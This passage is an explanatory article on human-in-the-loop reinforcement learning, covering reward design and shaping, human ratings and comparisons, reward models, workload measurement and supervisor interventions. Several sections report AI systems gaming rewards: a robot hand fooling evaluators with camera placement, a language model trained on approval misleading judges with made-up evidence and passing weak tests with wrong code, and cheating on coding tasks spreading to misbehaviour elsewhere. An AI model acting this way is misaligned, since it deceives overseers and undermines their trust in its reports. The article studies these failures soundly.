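# Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning: where human oversight improves agents and where it adds risk

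## What human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning is

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number that scores the result, and changes its behaviour to get higher scores over time. In human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, people give input to this process while the agent is being designed, trained, tested or used. For example, an engineer might steer a robot arm through a job so that the arm can copy the movement, or a manager might review a finished agent's test results and refuse to release it.

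Definitions of human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning vary in breadth. In robotics, the term often has a narrow meaning. *BEE* (2026), a paper on training robots on real hardware, for example, uses it for methods in which an operator guides the agent live while it practises. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) applies it to human teachers whose feedback speeds up or improves an agent's learning. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) has the widest definition, which also includes the people who set up the task beforehand and those who work with the agent afterwards. Anyone deciding where to place a person needs this wide definition, because people can also be involved before and after training.

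### A robot arm learns to insert a plug

Schoettler, Nair and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks*, trained a robot arm to push a USB plug into its socket. The task is hard because an error of one millimetre can make the insertion fail every time, and the arm must also press hard enough to overcome friction.

In the simplest version of their experiment, the state (the information the agent has about its situation at a given moment) consists of the position of the gripper and the vertical force on it. An action is a small movement of the gripper, and the agent chooses up to ten a second. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. The reward is 1 if the equipment detects a working electrical connection and 0 otherwise.

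The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ is the reward for the next, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now, and the same reward after 17 steps is worth 0.84. The arm therefore does better by inserting the plug quickly, although the reward does not explicitly include speed. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward would count, and the arm would have no reason to approach the socket.

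Nearly every step earns 0 under this reward, so an arm hovering four centimetres above the socket scores the same whether it moves closer or drifts away. Such a reward is called sparse. Many methods deal with it by using a critic, a learned estimate of the return that follows from a given action in a given state. Each update moves the critic's value for an action towards the reward the action earns at once, plus γ times the value of the best action available in the next state. Suppose the arm once inserts the plug by luck. The critic learns that the final push is worth about 1. On later updates it learns that the move before the push is worth 0.99, and the move before that 0.98. Value spreads backwards along the path in this way, while the policy shifts towards the actions the critic rates highly. This process can't begin until the arm has inserted the plug at least once, so a person who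 knows where the socket is can save the agent a lot of blind searching.

Whether the agent can use that person's help directly depends on which data its algorithm accepts. Each step produces a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. On-policy algorithms learn only from records that the current policy produced, and discard them after a policy update. Off-policy algorithms store records in a replay buffer and reuse them. They can also learn from actions that another policy chose, including those of a human with a joystick. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that reusing old data reduces the number of interactions the agent needs with the world, which matters when every interaction wears out a real plug. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Methods in Character Animation* (2022) adds that off-policy methods can use any data, however it arose.

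Schoettler and colleagues recorded joystick demonstrations and, besides storing them, added an imitation term to the training objective that pulls the agent's policy towards the demonstrator's actions, even clumsy ones. A critic, by contrast, scores a human action by the reward that followed.

### What people can contribute

Demonstrations are one of several kinds of input. The table lists the main kinds, with examples for the plug-inserting arm. The examples are invented, except those for the reward and the demonstrations.

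| Input | What a person does | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Reward design | An engineer decides that an electrical connection earns 1 and everything else 0 | The goal of the task |
| Demonstration | An operator inserts the plug with a joystick | A recording of a whole run to learn from |
| Rating | A technician scores one attempt from 1 to 5 | A number for that attempt |
| Comparison | A technician watches two attempts and picks the better | An order, with no measure of how much better |
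| Intervention | A supervisor takes over when the plug starts to jam | Corrective actions, and a sign that something was going wrong |
| Approval | An operator allows or refuses a push before the arm makes it | A barrier in front of one action |
| Release decision | A production manager admits the arm to the assembly line or sends it back | A judgement on the policy as a whole |

Approvals and release decisions can serve their purpose without teaching the agent anything, but the other inputs shape what it learns. Metz and colleagues, who surveyed 141 papers published between 2008 and 2024, classify this feedback by what the person intends. People may evaluate (ratings and comparisons), instruct (demonstrations and corrections) or describe, for example by stating a rule such as "never press while the plug is tilted". They may also give feedback unintentionally, for example by grimacing at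 a robot's cleaning. Developers can use ratings and comparisons to train a reward model that predicts the scores people would give, and human feedback was used this way to train ChatGPT.

Some of these inputs take people more effort than others. According to Metz and colleagues, deliberate feedback generally takes more thought than unintended reactions do, and demonstrations and descriptions take the most. Answering the system's question is quicker and easier than watching an agent and picking out the moments that deserve comment. Silence is also hard to interpret when a supervisor is supposed to watch and may comment at any time. A designer can treat it as agreement, but the supervisor may have looked away.

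### Four phases and a claim about benefits

Retzlaff and colleagues divide an agent's life into development, learning, evaluation and deployment, and say who acts in each stage. Their running example is a forestry robot that must find its way to a target and do jobs such as identifying tree species.

During development, a machine learning specialist defines the problem, the states, the actions and the reward, and picks the learning algorithm and its settings. A mistake in the reward could leave the robot unable to perform basic navigation. During learning, a domain expert, who knows forests but lacks the technical background to fully understand the model, gives feedback, advice or demonstrations under the specialists' close supervision, and may rule out some actions. During evaluation, the specialists look for glitches that arose in training, while the domain experts judge whether the robot's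 behaviour makes sense. Together they release the robot, train it further or go back and redefine the problem, so the phases can repeat. During deployment, the end-user works with the robot. Developers decide whether it should go on learning, keep a fixed policy or retrain when conditions change, and the customer and the end-user decide where and how to use it.

End-users choose where to deploy the agent, yet Retzlaff and colleagues describe them as people with a background in the field who lack the expertise to decide whether a policy is correct. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) identifies a related gap in the research, which has focused more on how agents learn from people than on whether users can tell that their feedback improved the policy.

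The survey's best-known thesis is that reinforcement learning is "fundamentally" a human-in-the-loop method, even when the finished agent performs its task alone. According to the survey, the usual picture of an agent that teaches itself leaves out how much human input and bias goes into defining the problem. The plug experiment supports this. Schoettler and colleagues describe its training as fully automated, but people chose the electrical connection as the reward, built a gripper setup that would not fail during training, and periodically replaced the USB adapter because wear made it smoother and easier to insert.

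Read this way, the thesis is hard to dispute, but it is also true of every agent ever built, including bad ones. It therefore does not help determine whether adding another person at a particular point would improve anything.

For that one needs a claim about benefits, and the survey does contain one. At the start of their discussion of deployment, Retzlaff and colleagues propose that the use of human-in-the-loop agents "can lead to significant performance gains" in all four phases. They then turn to making sure that the gains actually reach the end-user, and name mental overload and distrust among the things that may get in the way. (Distrust is half of a larger problem, since users can also trust an agent too much.)

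The article calls itself a position paper and a survey of explainability, meaning methods that show people why an agent acts as it does. It supports its position with examples, most prominently ChatGPT. In another example, an agent learned markedly faster when trainers could not only mark an action as wrong but also indicate a situation in which it would have been right. A third study found that agents were more likely to end up with inferior policies if they ignored human advice, even though the advice was imperfect. Retzlaff and colleagues do not combine trials with and without a person on a common scale to calculate an average effect. "Significant" therefore has no statistical meaning here, and they do not put a size on the gains. The examples show that human involvement can help, but not how often it does, and published examples probably lean towards the successes.

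Retzlaff and colleagues warn that human interventions do not always help, that users may need special training and an informative interface before their input improves the agent, and that trainers tend to give too much positive feedback. They also say that a deployed robot becomes less practical to use if it depends too heavily on its operator.

### Mental workload and how to measure it

Mental overload, the first of the two obstacles they name, is too much mental workload, which is the mental effort a task demands of a person. Researchers can infer workload from behaviour, such as answers that slow down as a session goes on, but more often they ask people about it directly.

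The usual questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center developed in the 1980s. NASA lists aircraft cockpits and control workstations among the settings where it has been used. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (Pahr and Di Bartolomeo, 2025) describes the full procedure. A person rates a task from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a high number is bad on every scale. The person also sees all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. Each scale's weight is the number of times it was picked, and the final score is the weighted average of the ratings.

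Weighting the ratings can change the workload score. Suppose a supervisor who has spent an hour correcting a robot rates mental demand 70, physical demand 10, temporal demand 60, performance 30, effort 50 and frustration 80. In the paired choices, the supervisor picks mental demand five times, temporal demand four, frustration three, effort two, performance once and physical demand never. The weighted score is (5×70 + 4×60 + 3×80 + 2×50 + 1×30) ÷ 15 = 64, while the plain average is 50.

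Many researchers skip the paired comparisons and report the plain average, the raw TLX. In practice, the two scores can differ just as much. In a small online experiment by Pahr and Di Bartolomeo, the seven people who completed the full version had a raw average of about 52 and a weighted score of about 65. Ten others, who filled in only the short version after a comparable task, averaged 50. A reader who compared the 65 with the 50 would conclude that the first group had worked much harder, even though the two groups' raw averages were nearly the same.

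Seven people are too few to show which version is better. Hart's own review of the questionnaire after twenty years found mixed results across 29 studies, with the short form more sensitive than the original in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest. Workload scores are therefore comparable only between studies that used the same version. The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) rates the questionnaire at 38% on a checklist of good practice in developing scales, which is another reason for some caution.

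Even a well-administered TLX has limits. Its total score combines mental demand with physical effort and frustration, so a supervisor with a heavy joystick may score high for reasons mostly unrelated to thinking. It does not measure how many hours the supervisor works. A low score is not evidence that the supervisor is catching errors, because someone who has stopped paying attention may also find the work easy.

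### Better than what, and at what cost in human time

The plug experiment shows how far the value of human input depends on the comparison. Schoettler and colleagues tested each method 25 times with the socket exactly where the robot expected it, and again with an error of one millimetre in the expected position. These are the successful insertions with the 0-or-1 reward:

| Method | Exact position | Error of 1 mm |
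|---|---|---|
| Learning alone | 11 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| Learning with joystick demonstrations | 25 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Hand-written controller, no learning | 25 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Hand-written controller plus a learned correction | 22 of 25 | 21 of 25 |

(The first two rows use the same learning algorithm, TD3. The last uses another, SAC, which managed only 4 and 2 successes when it learned alone.)

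Demonstrations raised the agent's successes from 11 to 25 out of 25 compared with learning alone, but a few lines of conventional control code also succeeded every time. When the socket was a millimetre out of place, demonstrations added only one success in 25 attempts, and the hand-written controller did almost twice as well. The paper's text is more favourable than these figures, crediting all the methods with very high success rates in this setting. The most robust result came when an engineer wrote the rough movement and the agent learned the fine adjustments.

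A fair comparison may also have to include a machine supervisor. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a system for training robots in which a second learned agent decides when to interrupt the first, which correction to make and when to hand back control, while a human can still take over as a safety backstop. If such a system works, an employer would want to know whether a human supervisor does better than a machine one, as well as better than an unassisted agent.

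Human involvement also takes time, but Schoettler and colleagues don't report how many hours went into recording the demonstrations or writing the controller. Few readers of a paper about algorithms would miss those figures, but they matter a great deal to someone planning to employ people. It also matters when the work occurs. An engineer writes a controller once, a supervisor in training is busy for as long as the training lasts, and an operator who approves actions is busy for as long as the agent runs. Evaluating any of these roles therefore means asking what alternative it improves on and how much human time it takes.

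## Writing the reward or learning it from people

Before an agent can learn, someone has to decide what earns it a reward. An engineer can write the reward as a formula or a short program, as Schoettler and colleagues did when they gave the plug-inserting arm a reward of 1 for a working connection. Alternatively, people can judge the agent's behaviour, and a model trained to predict their judgements can supply the reward. Roy (2024) notes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most researchers work on benchmarks that come with a reward already written, whereas in a real application the reward can decide whether the project succeeds.

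An engineer has to write a reward only once, and the written reward scores the same behaviour the same way every time and is open to inspection. It suits tasks in which a sensor or a program can easily detect success, such as making an electrical connection. Success is harder to detect in a backflip, which CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, uses as its example of a task whose reward is hard to write by hand. The engineer would have to describe a good flip in terms of joint angles and speeds, although almost anyone can recognise one. Learning the reward from people makes use of that ability, but the project needs people for as long as it collects judgements, the judgements vary from person to person, and they can only cover what people can see.

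### Shaping a hand-written reward

A sparse reward gives the agent no guidance before its first success, so engineers often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) traces this practice to animal training.

The obvious bonus for the plug arm would reward it for every centimetre it moves towards the socket. A well-known flaw of this kind of bonus is that an agent can keep earning it without reaching the goal. Klassen (2016), in a lecture on reward shaping, quotes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, because it earned a reward on the part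 of each lap that led towards the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The engineer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher the more promising the state looks. A step from s to the next state s′ then earns an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose the arm's potential is minus its distance from the socket in centimetres, and γ is 0.99. Moving from 4 centimetres to 3 earns 0.99 × (−3) + 4 = 1.03. Moving back earns 0.99 × (−4) + 3 = −0.96. An arm that rocks to and fro gains almost nothing by it.

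Over a whole run the bonuses cancel. For three steps, the discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

because each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the engineer sets the potential of final states to 0 and the run ends at s₃, only −Φ(s₀) remains. For an arm that starts 4 centimetres away, that is 4, whether it went straight to the socket or wandered about first. Shaping raises the return of every policy by the same amount, so the policy that was best before is still the best. Klassen's version of the proof works with the optimal value of each action, which is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. Shaping lowers this value by Φ(s) for every action in a state, and subtracting the same number from all of them leaves their order unchanged.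 Ng and colleagues also showed that, unless the engineer knows something more about the environment, any other form of bonus may change which policy is best.

This guarantee covers the best policy, not the agent's progress towards it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such results show that shaping is safe, but not that it is useful. "Safe" here also doesn't rule out harm during training. In an experiment by Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), reported in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, agents had to cross a small grid through the one gap in a line of lava and could see only the squares near them. A potential based on the shortest open path made them learn faster. A potential based on straight-line distance gave no detectable benefit over the plain reward and more than doubled lava deaths early in training.

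The rule about final states helps to explain the deaths. Falling into lava ends the episode, so the potential jumps from a negative number to 0. Halfway to the goal, that fatal step earned a bonus of about 0.5, compared with 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. The bonuses even out over a whole episode, but an agent at the start of training has not learned this yet. Replacing the formula with a bonus that rewarded progress but did not penalise retreat was even worse, and none of 20 agents learned the task.

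Shaping also depends on details that should not matter in theory. Adding a constant to the potential does not change which states the engineer prefers, but *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that it can make shaping more effective. Perhaps for such reasons, many engineers use simpler bonuses that lack the guarantee. Most successful robot learning has relied on such bonuses, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*. The formula prevents one serious kind of mistake, but the engineer still has to know roughly how the agent can reach the goal.

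### Experts who fitted the reward to the algorithm

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% said they had arrived at their latest reward by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 people design rewards. All had studied reinforcement learning or used it in research, and 17 were doctoral students. Each had an hour to train the best agent they could for a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gets hungry again a step after eating, becomes thirsty at random and can't eat while thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. Participants chose the algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

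More than half of the participants (53%) submitted a reward that did not encode the task in every layout of the grid. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and 1 for being neither. Because rewards add up, the agent does best under these values by drinking forever, collecting 0.3 a step, instead of walking to the food, even though the values look reasonable as a ranking of situations. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of the participants set their values by weighing how good each situation was, while only 30% mentioned how reward accumulates over time.

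Participants also fitted their rewards to the algorithm they were using. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had tried but not submitted a reward that did much better under one of three standard algorithms. One of them tried a reward that scored about 138,000 over all of training with the DDQN algorithm, then submitted one that scored about 1,000 with it. It is fairly easy to fail this test, since one better result under any of the three algorithms is enough, and participants were competing for a bonus with an algorithm they chose themselves.

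The computer experiments in the same paper are harder to dismiss. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents performed after training on them, then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked them again. The rankings were almost uncorrelated, with coefficients between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order. A team that changes its algorithm after tuning a reward will probably need to tune the reward again.

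In this task, 97% of the participants shaped the reward, even though every available algorithm could learn from the plain score, which encodes the task correctly by definition. The evidence is limited to one toy task and one hour, but an engineer would still do well to try the plain score first.

### Ratings while the agent acts

People naturally score a situation by how good it looks, which is a mistake when the agent will add the scores up. Another approach is to accept these judgements but not add them up. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced a method called TAMER that does this. A trainer watches the agent and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The agent learns a model that predicts the rating for each action in each state, and takes the action with the highest prediction. It does not look ahead, because the trainer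 is supposed to have considered the consequences before pressing the key.

Adding up ratings would also go wrong because trainers tend to praise more than they criticise. Suppose a trainer gives 1 for each step towards the goal and −0.5 for each step away. An agent that maximises the total can step forwards and backwards indefinitely, gaining about 0.5 per cycle, whereas reaching the goal ends the ratings. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, call such loops positive reward cycles and cite earlier research in which they often appeared. TAMER avoids them by ignoring future ratings.

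Human ratings also arrive late, typically 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event. This hardly matters in Tetris, where the agent in Knox and Stone's experiment took more than a second over each move. In their other test, Mountain Car, a simulated car has to rock between two hills to build up speed. The agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, so it had taken several more actions by the time the trainer pressed a key. Knox and Stone therefore divided each rating among recent actions, assuming that the trainer was equally likely to be rating any moment between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier. If the key press comes just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets a quarter, and the two before that get three eighths each. When the trainer presses nothing, the agent does not update its model, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

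Nine people, some of whom could not program, trained Tetris agents by rating their play. After two practice runs, their agents cleared about 66 lines a game by the third game. The automatic learners in the comparison had learned little or nothing by then, but the best of them cleared more than 500,000 lines a game after 3,000 games. Most of the human trainers had stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further. Their ratings helped the agents learn quickly but limited how good they became. That makes ratings a good choice when trials are hard to run, but a poor one when the agent can easily practise in simulation.

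TAMER assumes that a given action in a given state always deserves the same rating. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing a patch of green squares. The dog in fact followed a fixed script. For two episodes it behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group, and in the third episode all the dogs took the same acceptable detour. On average, participants rated the first step of this detour positively only when it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour. On a scale from −50 to 50, the step averaged 9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after acceptable behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour.

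MacGlashan and colleagues built their own method, COACH, around this finding. It treats a rating as an estimate of the advantage of an action,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q(s, a) is the return that follows from action a in state s, and V(s) is the return the agent can expect there with its present policy. A mediocre action has a positive advantage for a bad agent and a negative one for a good agent. As the agent takes up a good action, V(s) rises towards Q(s, a) and the advantage shrinks to zero, which matches the way trainers praise less as time goes on. COACH uses each rating to make the action it refers to more likely or less likely, without first fitting a model of the ratings. To allow for the delay, it applies the rating to what the agent did about 0.2 seconds earlier and, more weakly, to what came before that.

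The difference appeared in tests on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each, but it learned only three of them with TAMER and tended to forget earlier lessons. In one TAMER test, the trainer taught the robot to stay still by pressing the reward key many times in quick succession, then later rewarded the same behaviour with a single press. The robot drove off because the smaller reward lowered its estimate of how highly the trainer rated staying still. These results are weak evidence for COACH, since the only trainer was one of the paper's authors, but the fault in TAMER follows from its design.

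### Comparisons and reward models

A rating only has a fixed meaning if the trainer keeps to one scale, and the dog experiment suggests that people don't. Comparisons remove the scale. The system shows a person two short clips of the agent's behaviour, A and B, and asks which is better. A reward model, usually a neural network, gives each clip a score, R(A) and R(B), by adding up the rewards it predicts for the steps in the clip. A formula turns the two scores into a prediction of the person's answer:

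P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

With R(A) = 2 and R(B) = 1, the scores differ by 1, so the model predicts that a person will choose A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 1/1.37 ≈ 0.73. If the person chooses A, training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the person chooses B, training narrows it by almost three times as much, because that answer was further from the prediction. After many such answers, the agent trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the model's output as its reward. As the agent improves, people compare clips of its new behaviour, and the model trains on those comparisons too.

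The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73. The designer therefore can't work out which score should count as zero by comparing equally long clips. This matters if the agent can influence how long a run lasts, because a small positive amount added to every step rewards the agent for dawdling, like the one that stood drinking at the water.

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that this method could train neural networks on fairly complex tasks. They used simulated robots and Atari games, and hid the real score from the agent. Contractors with no special expertise compared clips one or two seconds long. The system trained several reward models on their answers in parallel, then chose the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most, so that each new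 answer would be informative.

On the robot tasks, an agent trained on about 700 comparisons came close to one trained on the real score when a program that knew the score supplied the answers. Answers from people were usually slightly less effective, though they worked better on one task. The Atari games used 5,500 human comparisons each, with mixed results. In the driving game Enduro, the agent did better than one trained on the real score because people gave it credit for trying to overtake. In Q\*bert, it failed to get past the first level, possibly because such short clips are confusing. Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. There was no existing reward for backflips to compare it with, and tasks like this are the reason for learning a reward from people.

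OpenAI's announcement of the work also described a failure in which a simulated robot hand, meant to grasp an object, learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping. The evaluators approved because they could not judge depth from a flat image. The researchers addressed the problem by adding lines to the scene that made depth visible. The reward model had learned the evaluators' judgements correctly, so more comparisons of the same kind would not have helped.

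### Why a reward model wears out

Even when people judge correctly, a reward model only approximates their judgement, and training favours behaviour that the model overrates. If the model's errors were only random, the agent's true quality would still rise, but more slowly than its score, because a search for high scores finds some behaviour that is good and some that the model overrates by accident. True quality begins to fall when the agent reaches behaviour unlike anything in the comparisons used to train the reward model, or when the model has learned to reward something that goes with quality only up to a point, such as length. Useful answers are often longer than useless ones, but padding an answer doesn't make it useful. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which a language model trained on a reward model of readers'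 votes produced long answers of lower quality.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Testing many degrees of optimisation on people would have cost too much, so they let one large reward model stand in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its answers. They then optimised language models against the small ones. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, levelled off and fell. When they optimised by generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest score, the true gain followed the curve

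gain = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the outputs have moved from those of the original model, calculated as the square root of a standard statistical distance called the KL divergence, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.1 for β, the gain peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and falls to zero when d is 10. With reinforcement learning, the curve had a slightly different form, but it also rose and then fell. Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline.

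Developers usually respond by penalising the agent for moving too far from the original model. In these experiments the penalty worked much like stopping early, in that it kept the model from going past the peak of the curve but did not raise the peak. Collecting new comparisons as the agent changes does more, because it corrects the reward model on the agent's current behaviour. In an earlier experiment with the game Pong, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, and one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it played endless rallies.

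### Evaluators who accepted more wrong answers

New comparisons help only if the people making them can tell good work from bad. Wen and colleagues tested whether training a model on human approval makes its errors harder for people to spot. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. The 35 people who judged story answers had three minutes per question. Ten students checked the programs, with ten minutes for each and the option to run their own tests.

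People approved of more outputs after training, although correctness barely changed. They also made more mistakes, and in particular accepted more of the wrong outputs:

| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
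| Story questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators had not become careless. They used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Those programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people look for first. The trained model's arguments about the stories had fewer contradictions and more convincing made-up evidence. Time was short, though, because the average story takes about 15 minutes to read.

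Researchers dispute how much of this would happen in ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the original paper's code and found that it cut the stories off early, leaving too little text to answer the question in about 87% of cases. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, without any of the story. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model had no basis for judging correctness, so training could only reward sounding right. The original team replied that they had limited the information by design, because human judges in earlier work had not had the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other aids, and that the original paper doesn't mention the restriction.

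They repeated the training for the general reward model with the full stories, a newer language model and room for it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%. With the newer model but the stories cut again, accuracy was barely better than guessing, but it didn't fall as the reward rose, so the missing text isn't the whole explanation. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They also found a milder version of the fault in the programming setting, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short.

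The table therefore still shows that people can become worse judges of a model after it has trained on a stand-in for their approval. It is poor evidence that this happens in a competently run project, or that the effect would be as large there. Chandna and colleagues accept that it has happened in released products trained on their users' feedback. The dispute does establish that much depends on the information available to the judge. Before paying for more judgements, a developer should check that both the people and the reward model have the material they need to recognise a correct answer.

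Other remedies change either the help that judges get or the way the agent learns. Wen and colleagues point to systems that break a task into parts, write test cases, criticise an answer or argue the other side, but note that few of these have been tested on errors that mislead people. They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on their own model. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed MONA, in which the agent does not look ahead, as in TAMER. An overseer approves each step according to where it seems likely to lead, and the agent gets no credit for later results, so it has no incentive to prepare a deception over several steps. The drawback, also shared with TAMER, is that the agent can't learn good long plans that the overseer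 would not have recognised.

### Where people still supply the reward in 2026

As of 2026, human judgement has become a less common source of reward mainly where a program can check the result. For mathematics, the program compares the final answer with a known one or runs a proof checker, and for code it runs tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek described this approach in an influential January 2025 report on its model DeepSeek-R1. The first version of the model learned to reason using only rewards for correct answers and correct format. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models at that stage because it had found that models exploit them during large-scale training. For the finished model, it added reward models of human preferences to make general answers helpful and harmless.

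That division still broadly holds. Developers use people's preferences where no program can judge whether a result is good, as with tone, tact, the quality of an essay or how much help to give with a risky request. Even there, they often have another language model compare answers using written principles, so people write and check the principles and compare fewer answers themselves. In robotics, the reward is automatic if a sensor can detect success, as with the plug. Otherwise a person or a model trained on human labels has to judge whether the robot did the job.

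Language models have also begun to write rewards in place of engineers, but the old problems remain. The language-model-written rewards in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) don't follow the potential-based form, so they aren't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. The paper warns that bonuses given at every step can make an agent prefer longer episodes, which repeats the reward-design mistake made with the 1998 cyclist.

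Automatic checks are hand-written rewards too, and agents exploit their gaps. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the training reward came from two easy tests, chosen to imitate the way people check code. The model learned to write incorrect programs that also passed the evaluators' own tests. The damage may also spread beyond the task. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, build on work by Anthropic in which models that found ways to cheat on coding tasks later misbehaved in other settings. Google DeepMind (2020) attributes such loopholes to the task specification, not the learning algorithm. If so, replacing raters with tests moves the human work to whoever writes the tests, and a project should use some of the time this frees to try to cheat its own checks before the agent does.

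## Letting a person take control during training

A supervisor who can take the controls during training can shorten the agent's wait for its first reward. *HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a driving lesson, in which the learner drives and the instructor takes over when an accident looks likely. The instructor prevents the crash and shows the learner what to do instead. Recorded demonstrations are less useful for this because they cover only the situations the demonstrator got into, whereas an intervention starts from a situation that the agent's own mistakes produced.

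### Two policies, one robot

While a supervisor watches, either the person or the agent may choose the next action. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, write the combined behaviour as

π′ = gπ_h + (1 − g)π

Here π is the agent's policy, the probability that it takes each action, and π_h is the same for the supervisor. The number g, between 0 and 1, is the probability that the supervisor takes over at this moment, and π′ is the robot's resulting policy. Suppose the plug starts to jam. The agent would lift the arm with probability 0.2 and otherwise keep pressing, while the supervisor would certainly lift it. If the supervisor takes over with probability 0.5, the robot lifts the arm with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

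Training a robot doesn't require knowing g, since the supervisor just decides when to take over. The formula matters because the robot's experience comes from π′, while training aims to produce a good π. This difference usually calls for an off-policy algorithm. It also means that a high success rate during training may be partly due to the supervisor. π′ and π are the same only when g is zero, so researchers track the intervention rate, the share of steps under human control, as a sign of progress.

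Several things affect g. *MILE* (2025) models people as more likely to step in when the possible outcome is worse, as with a robot holding a glass jar, and less likely when intervening is more burdensome. Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded eight people supervising simulated robots over 24 training runs. The supervisors took over when the robot had made no progress for a while, although its action just before a takeover was hardly worse than its other actions. A supervisor's g therefore depends on the recent past as well as the present state.

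### Copying a correction or scoring it

The simplest way to use a correction is to train the agent to copy it. An agent trained only to copy demonstrations makes small errors that lead it into states the demonstrations don't cover, where it makes larger errors. To address this, HG-DAgger, a method from 2019, adds the supervisor's corrections to the demonstrations and retrains the agent to copy both. The agent learns to recover from its typical mistakes, but it also learns the supervisor's clumsiness.

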